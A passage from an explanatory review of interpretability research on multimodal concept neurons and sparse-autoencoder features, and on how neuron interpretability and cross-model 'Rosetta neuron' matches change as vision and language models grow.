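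DeSTA2.5-Audio is the only one of the three whose language model stayed fixed during training on sound, as GPT-J did during training on images. Training on audio and text changed the language models in the other two, which may have strengthened the shared neurons or created some of them. But DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a different base model and receives a written transcript of any speech, so the study can't show which difference explains its weaker results. Testing the same language model with fixed and with adjustable weights would help separate these explanations.

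### Features that cross modalities in Claude

Anthropic's researchers have found similar links in its Claude models, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The autoencoders were trained only on Claude's activations on text, but some of their features were also active when Claude processed images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded to both text about the bridge and pictures of it.

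This shows that Claude uses some of the same directions for pictures and text. If the directions were entirely separate, we wouldn't expect an autoencoder trained only on text to learn ones that also worked for pictures. The result doesn't show that the concepts existed before Claude learned from images, as they did in GPT-J, because Claude could already interpret images when the autoencoders were trained.

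On text, the bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and it rated the strong ones as highly consistent with the features' labels. The researchers chose these four because their meanings were straightforward. The ratings used only text, so they don't measure precision on images. The researchers found it harder to measure recall, which is how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present.

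In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a feature changing what a model writes. They trained an autoencoder on a language-model layer of a model that accepts images and found a feature that responds to canoes and kayaks on water. When they held this feature at a high value and asked the model for a story about Alice and Bob based on a picture, the characters went paddling.

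### Eyes and smiles in drawings made of text

Language models can also process drawings written as text, which don't pass through a vision encoder. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into pictures, and SVG is code that lists shapes with their positions and sizes. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to the eyes of an ASCII face, the circles that form an SVG face's eyes, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed any code comments that might have named the parts.

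The feature depends on context. An @ sign doesn't activate it alone, but does when the lines above it begin to form a head. In SVG, the circles for the eyes activate it only if they come after the circle for the face. This makes it unlikely that the feature merely responds to certain characters, but dependence on context can also make features miss things they should detect. In an SVG dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Changing the order could also make a feature respond to the wrong thing. In another SVG dog, drawn by a language model, the researchers moved the code for the mouth away from that for the eyes, and a mouth feature then responded most to the dog's red collar.

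Researchers could also change Claude's drawings by adjusting features. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model to copy a smiling face while they suppressed a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown. At an intermediate setting, it drew a straight mouth. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features that promote a word, as GPT-J's horse neuron does, worked better for changing drawings than features that respond to a concept in the input. Tarng and colleagues call the word-promoting features "motor neurons", although they are autoencoder features. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the experiments mostly involve concrete things like faces and animals.

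### Reading concepts as words

Another approach skips individual units and estimates which words a model's internal state is likely to lead to. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, do this for vision-language models with a method called MC-Lens. They measure how a small change in an intermediate state h affects the language model's final state, then average this over many questions about pictures to get a table of effects, J. The score for a word w is

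u_w · Norm(Jh),

where Norm is the model's usual rescaling step and u_w is the list of weights it uses to score that word as output. If "bicycle" ranks near the top for a patch that shows a bicycle, Huang and Wang consider the concept readable there. For image patches, they first subtract the average state for ordinary photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative words rank highly for every picture.

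The MC-Lens paper reports that concepts are readable even inside the vision encoder, before the projection. This is compatible with Schwettmann and colleagues' finding that the projection's output doesn't resemble words, because the two methods measure different things. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the converted patches directly with word vectors. MC-Lens includes the average effect of all the later layers, so "bicycle" can rank highly for a patch that doesn't resemble the word if later layers tend to turn such patches into it.

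Which concepts can be read from the language model also depends on the question, such as whether it asks about an object's identity or its colour. When Huang and Wang trained a model to connect images with language, concepts became readable early in training, but the model learned to select the relevant one reliably only later. Changing the directions for a concept could steer the model's answers to questions that needed several steps of reasoning, which suggests that the model uses those directions.

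The method provides limited evidence about concept neurons because it reads directions that can involve every neuron in a layer, so it can't show whether any one neuron represents bicycles. J is an average linear approximation and may be wrong for a particular picture. The method can also only express concepts in the model's vocabulary. Its basic version handles single-token concepts, and even "bicycle" becomes two tokens in Qwen3-VL when no space precedes it. Huang and Wang extend it to sets of related tokens, which generally made their interventions stronger, but a visual property that people have no word for would still be hard to find. The word "conscious" in the title refers to global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes selected information widely available. Huang and Wang do not claim that the models have experiences.

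## Does concept-level structure survive as models grow?

Larger models have more neurons, so each concept might be more likely to get its own. But they also learn more concepts, which compete for the extra neurons. Suppose a model grows from 1,000 neurons to 10,000, and the number with one clear meaning grows from 100 to 300. The larger model has three times as many such neurons, but they make up only 3% of its total, down from 10%.

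Whether concept-level structure survives as models grow depends on three questions: whether a typical neuron stays interpretable, whether some neurons become clearer, and whether researchers can still recover concepts at all, perhaps from combinations of neurons. Goh and colleagues' work on CLIP does not answer the first two. They found multimodal neurons in models of every size they examined, but feature visualization worked poorly on the largest, and either the neurons or the method could be the cause.

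### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested typical neurons. For each neuron, they showed people the nine images that activated it most and the nine that activated it least. They then showed two new images, one from each extreme, and asked which belonged with the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right half the time.

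The researchers compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The models also differed in architecture and in training data, which ranged from about 1 million ImageNet photographs to 400 million images with captions. One model had extra training to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. The researchers drew about 84 neurons at random from each model, and 30 people judged each neuron. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

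When shown photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. Neither a larger model nor more training data improved their accuracy. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

Zimmermann and colleagues made feature visualizations for seven models, and in all seven the visualizations were less helpful than photographs. The usual settings, which earlier researchers had tuned on GoogLeNet, did not suit the other models. Even two neurons in the same layer could need different settings, so the team adjusted them for each neuron. Goh and colleagues' difficulty with the largest CLIP model therefore plausibly came at least partly from the visualization method.

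A score of 80% makes neurons look easier to understand than they are, because the new images came from the extremes of each neuron's range. The researchers also ran a harder version, on only two models, with images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with feature visualizations. This drop fits the evidence from CLIP's "East Africa" neuron and others that a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to its moderate ones.

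The study is good evidence against a large gain from size, but not against a small one. The researchers chose the number of neurons so they could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that mattered in practice. They also mostly compared different architectures rather than one architecture at many sizes.

A neuron with mixed meanings can also score well on this task. If a neuron responds to cats and to cars, its nine strongest images might show five cats and four cars, and a participant who then sees a new picture of a car would easily match it to them. The neuron could score close to 100% even though it is polysemantic. Participants can also succeed by spotting what the weakly activating images have in common. The score measures whether people can predict a neuron's extreme responses, not whether the neuron has a single meaning.

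### From 767 neurons to 70 million

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for whole models. In a follow-up, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network that rates how similar two images look to people. For each new image q, they calculated

Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples).

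If q⁺ is the new image that really activates the neuron more and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))),

where α controls how confident the estimate is. In a made-up case, q⁺ has similarities of 0.7 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.5 and 0.6. The two values of Δ are 0.3 and −0.1, so they differ by 0.4. If α is 5, p is 0.88. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

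The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. They also used the measure to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two models, and 236 new participants confirmed the predicted order.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The average score per model ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet, the average score also fell during training as accuracy improved, after first rising to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with complex ones that people find harder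 to recognise.

This larger sample is further evidence that progress in image models has not made the typical neuron easier to predict. However, better training can raise a model's accuracy without increasing its size. Within a model, wider layers tended to score higher, as expected from superposition theory, although width also varies with depth.

The automated measure may also undervalue concept neurons. For example, the images that activate CLIP's Spider-Man neuron look very different. A person who knows the character can connect them, but their similarity score might still be low. The measure agrees with human judgments across hundreds of randomly chosen neurons, but it could still be wrong about a rare type.

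### How researchers match neurons across models

Another way to look for structure is to search for neurons that recur across separately trained models. This also tests the universality claim that Olah and colleagues made in 2020. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for such neurons in eight vision models, including classifiers, a CLIP model, networks trained without labels and image generators.

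The researchers produce images with a generator, record its neurons' activations, and then run the images through a second model. Each neuron gives a grid of activations per image, and the researchers resize the grids to match. They then calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, across all positions in all images. A high correlation means that two neurons tend to be active in the same places in the same images.

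Every neuron has a closest counterpart in another model, even if the match is poor, so the researchers kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest counterpart. Suppose neuron A₁ in one model correlates best with B₁ in another, at 0.6, but B₁ correlates better with A₂, at 0.8. The pair A₁ and B₁ fails, but A₂ and B₁ pass if A₂ also correlates best with B₁. The 2023 study used a looser criterion, requiring each neuron to be among the other's five closest counterparts. To extend the matches to several models, the researchers kept only the generator's neurons that had a match in every model.

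*Rosetta Neurons* typically found around 50 shared concepts for a given dataset and set of models. For pictures of tench, a fish that ImageNet photos often show in an angler's hands, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hands and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone. The method doesn't use labels, so it can find features that Network Dissection's list would miss. Some of the shared patterns it finds are hard to name, so a Rosetta neuron isn't necessarily a concept neuron.

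The matches carried useful information about the images. When the researchers made a cat generator's neurons activate as their counterparts did for a photograph of a dog, the generator produced a cat in the dog's pose. Comparing positions within each picture makes the test stricter, but a correlation still can't prove that two neurons detect the same thing.

### How the number of matches grows

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to transformers of many sizes. They studied the hidden units of the feed-forward networks and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match.

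| | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Families | OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, each matched with image generators | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, matched with one another |
| Parameters | About 80 million to 5 billion | About 100 million to 30 billion |
| Neurons | 40,000 to 600,000 | 40,000 to 2 million |
| Inputs | 50,000 generated images | About 10 million tokens of text |

In both kinds of model, the number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed

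R = cxᵅ,

where x is the average number of neurons in the matched models, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent of 1 would mean that matches keep pace with the model, and an exponent of 0 that their number never changes. At 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share of the model falls by 60%.

The pattern depends on what the models learned. Networks with random, untrained weights produced few matches, with no steady growth. Shuffling one trained model's activations so that the inputs no longer lined up left only 20 to 100 matches. Loosening the matching rule raised the counts but kept the exponents in a similar range.

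The fits look very close, but some rest on little data. The DINOv2 curve has only three sizes, and almost any steady growth looks like a straight line on such a graph with so few points. The OpenCLIP and Pixio curves have five. The generators at the three smaller sizes also come from one family, while those at the largest come from two others, so they differ in more than size.

### Matched neurons become clearer and the rest more mixed

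To judge the meaning of neurons in vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where it was active. They asked GPT-5.4 whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. At each model size, they tested five separate groups of 100 Rosetta neurons and five groups of 100 other neurons.

As OpenCLIP models grew, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of their Rosetta neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of their other neurons. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the image generators. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

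The measure used for language models needs no judge. It compares each neuron's outgoing weights with the model's vector for every token in its vocabulary, then calculates how much a few unusually strong matches stand out from the rest (the "excess kurtosis" of the values). A neuron that promotes a handful of related words scores high, and one that slightly affects thousands of words scores near zero. As the models grew, the average score rose among Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero among the others.

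Rosetta neurons also became more specialised in larger language models. Their strongest activations came increasingly from code and mathematics, while a random sample of other neurons showed no such shift. One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B seemed to respond to JavaScript. The researchers used it to rank functions from a collection in six programming languages, then kept the top ones until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6% of the total. Precision and recall were both about 98%. Another neuron from the same layer, also labelled as a JavaScript neuron based on its top examples, did little better than random selection.

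This result is much better than that of AlexNet's monarch butterfly neuron. But it comes from only one neuron, which the researchers chose as the most active of the Rosetta neurons labeled JavaScript. They also averaged its activation over whole functions, which makes the language easier to identify than it would be from a single token.

### A possible explanation

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank features by importance, so that the feature with rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score, sᵣ, which is high when one neuron represents that feature with little interference from others. A network of N neurons then maximises

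Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where wᵣ is the importance and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning up a clear one. The best solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off, r₀, and zero for the rest, which remain in superposition. The cut-off grows roughly as N^(1/β). If β is 2, four times as many neurons roughly double it, as in this example.

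| Feature's rank | Isolation with a cut-off of 100 | Isolation with a cut-off of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.78 |

If a feature needs a score of at least 2 to produce a match, 57 features qualify in the smaller network and 115 in the larger one. The number of matches roughly doubles when the number of neurons quadruples, and the features that already had matches become clearer. Features that remain mixed are hard to match because they can mix differently in each network.

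The account predicts both the polarization and the slow growth, but it assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size and that separately trained networks rank features in roughly the same order. Simulations agreed with the formulas, but the researchers had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore confirmed that the matching procedure would find such a pattern, but did not test whether training produces one.

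### Do the studies conflict?

People found the typical neuron no clearer in larger models, while GPT-5.4 judged some neurons to be clearer in them. Both can be true because the average can stay nearly flat while the gap between two groups of neurons widens. In the following example, the percentages of clear neurons and the number of matches in the smaller model are invented, and the number of matches grows with an exponent of 0.6.

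| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Rosetta neurons | 4,000 (10%) | 15,900 (4%) |
| Rosetta neurons that are clear | 60% | 90% |
| Other neurons that are clear | 30% | 27% |
| All neurons that are clear | 33% | 29.5% |

The overall share falls by 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of 84 neurons from the larger model would include only three or four Rosetta neurons, and a change this small would be very hard to detect with the 2023 method.

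In the example, the average falls slightly even though Rosetta neurons become much clearer, because they make up a smaller share of all neurons. Dravid and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the typical neuron gets slightly worse as models grow, rather than staying the same. The negative correlation with accuracy across 835 models fits this better than the flat result from nine models, though neither study compared matched and unmatched neurons.

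Separate evidence suggests that a model's average score can combine distinct groups of neurons. In the models whose neurons varied most, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found two peaks in the distribution of scores, one at about the level of other models and one only slightly above chance. The best neurons scored about equally well in nearly all 835 models, so the differences between models came mainly from how many neurons were hard to interpret. The two CLIP models in the 2023 study also varied by layer, with later layers much easier to interpret than early ones. This difference was much smaller in the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

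The studies could also appear to conflict partly because they measured different things. If a neuron for cats becomes a neuron for cats and cars as models grow, GPT-5.4 should change its answer from yes to no, but people could predict the neuron's top images as well as before. Running both tests on the same Rosetta and ordinary neurons, in one family of models at several sizes, would show how much of the difference comes from the measures.

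### How reliable is the polarization result?

Using a language model as the judge is one weak point. Dravid and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 by showing it a neuron's top 20 images and asking which of ten new images would also activate the neuron. Five were the next most activating images and five came from the bottom half of the range. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time. The top images evidently help it predict what else activates a neuron, but the check didn't compare its judgments of whether a neuron has a single meaning with people's judgments.

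The check also used only the smallest OpenCLIP model. If larger models have more abstract features that GPT-5.4 often fails to recognise, it would wrongly judge more of their neurons to be mixed. That could explain the decline among ordinary neurons, but it would not easily explain the rise among Rosetta neurons.

The shares of neurons judged monosemantic depend on the procedure. GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic as the number of images per neuron rose from 2 to 50, although the gap between the two groups remained. The test used only top images, so it left out moderate activations, as is usual with this method. The instructions also allowed features that are hard to name, so a neuron could be judged monosemantic without being a concept neuron.

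Selection may exaggerate the rise in Rosetta neurons' clarity. A neuron that responds cleanly to one feature is easier to match, so Rosetta neurons should be clearer than average at any model size. The matched share shrinks as models grow, which may make the selection stricter, and the clearest 4% of neurons will look better than the clearest 10% even if the neurons are no different. But stricter selection would also leave more fairly clear neurons in the unmatched group and make that group look better, whereas it looked worse as models grew. Selection alone therefore can't explain both trends.

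The choice of images limits which neurons can match. The generators produced pictures of ImageNet's categories, many of which are dogs and none of which is Spider-Man or Donald Trump. These pictures would have revealed little about what a neuron for either responds to, and the neuron would also have needed a counterpart in an image generator to match. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether CLIP's multimodal neurons become clearer or more mixed as models grow.

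Extending the trends to today's largest models is also risky. The vision models in the 2023 study had at most 89 million parameters, and those in the 2026 study had at most about 5 billion. The language models had at most about 30 billion, while developers have released models with hundreds of billions. Dravid and colleagues also tested only language models without the further training that turns them into assistants.

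DINOv3, the model family that succeeded DINOv2, is an exception to this pattern, with no steady growth in Rosetta neurons as model size increases. Its training makes intermediate representations keep some of the statistics they had earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged across neurons. If so, the trend depends on training method as well as model size.

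### Recovering concepts from many neurons

A concept without its own neuron may still be recoverable from a direction that combines many neurons, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. The search for Rosetta neurons can't measure how common such directions are, because it compares neurons one at a time. If two models represented the same concept along directions that each involved hundreds of neurons, the search would find no match.

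In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in scores between a layer's own neurons and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This may not count against the autoencoders, because the measure, like the human task it imitates, doesn't penalise mixed meanings. An autoencoder that split a cat-and-car neuron into separate features for cats and cars might not score any higher, because the original neuron's top images were already easy to match.
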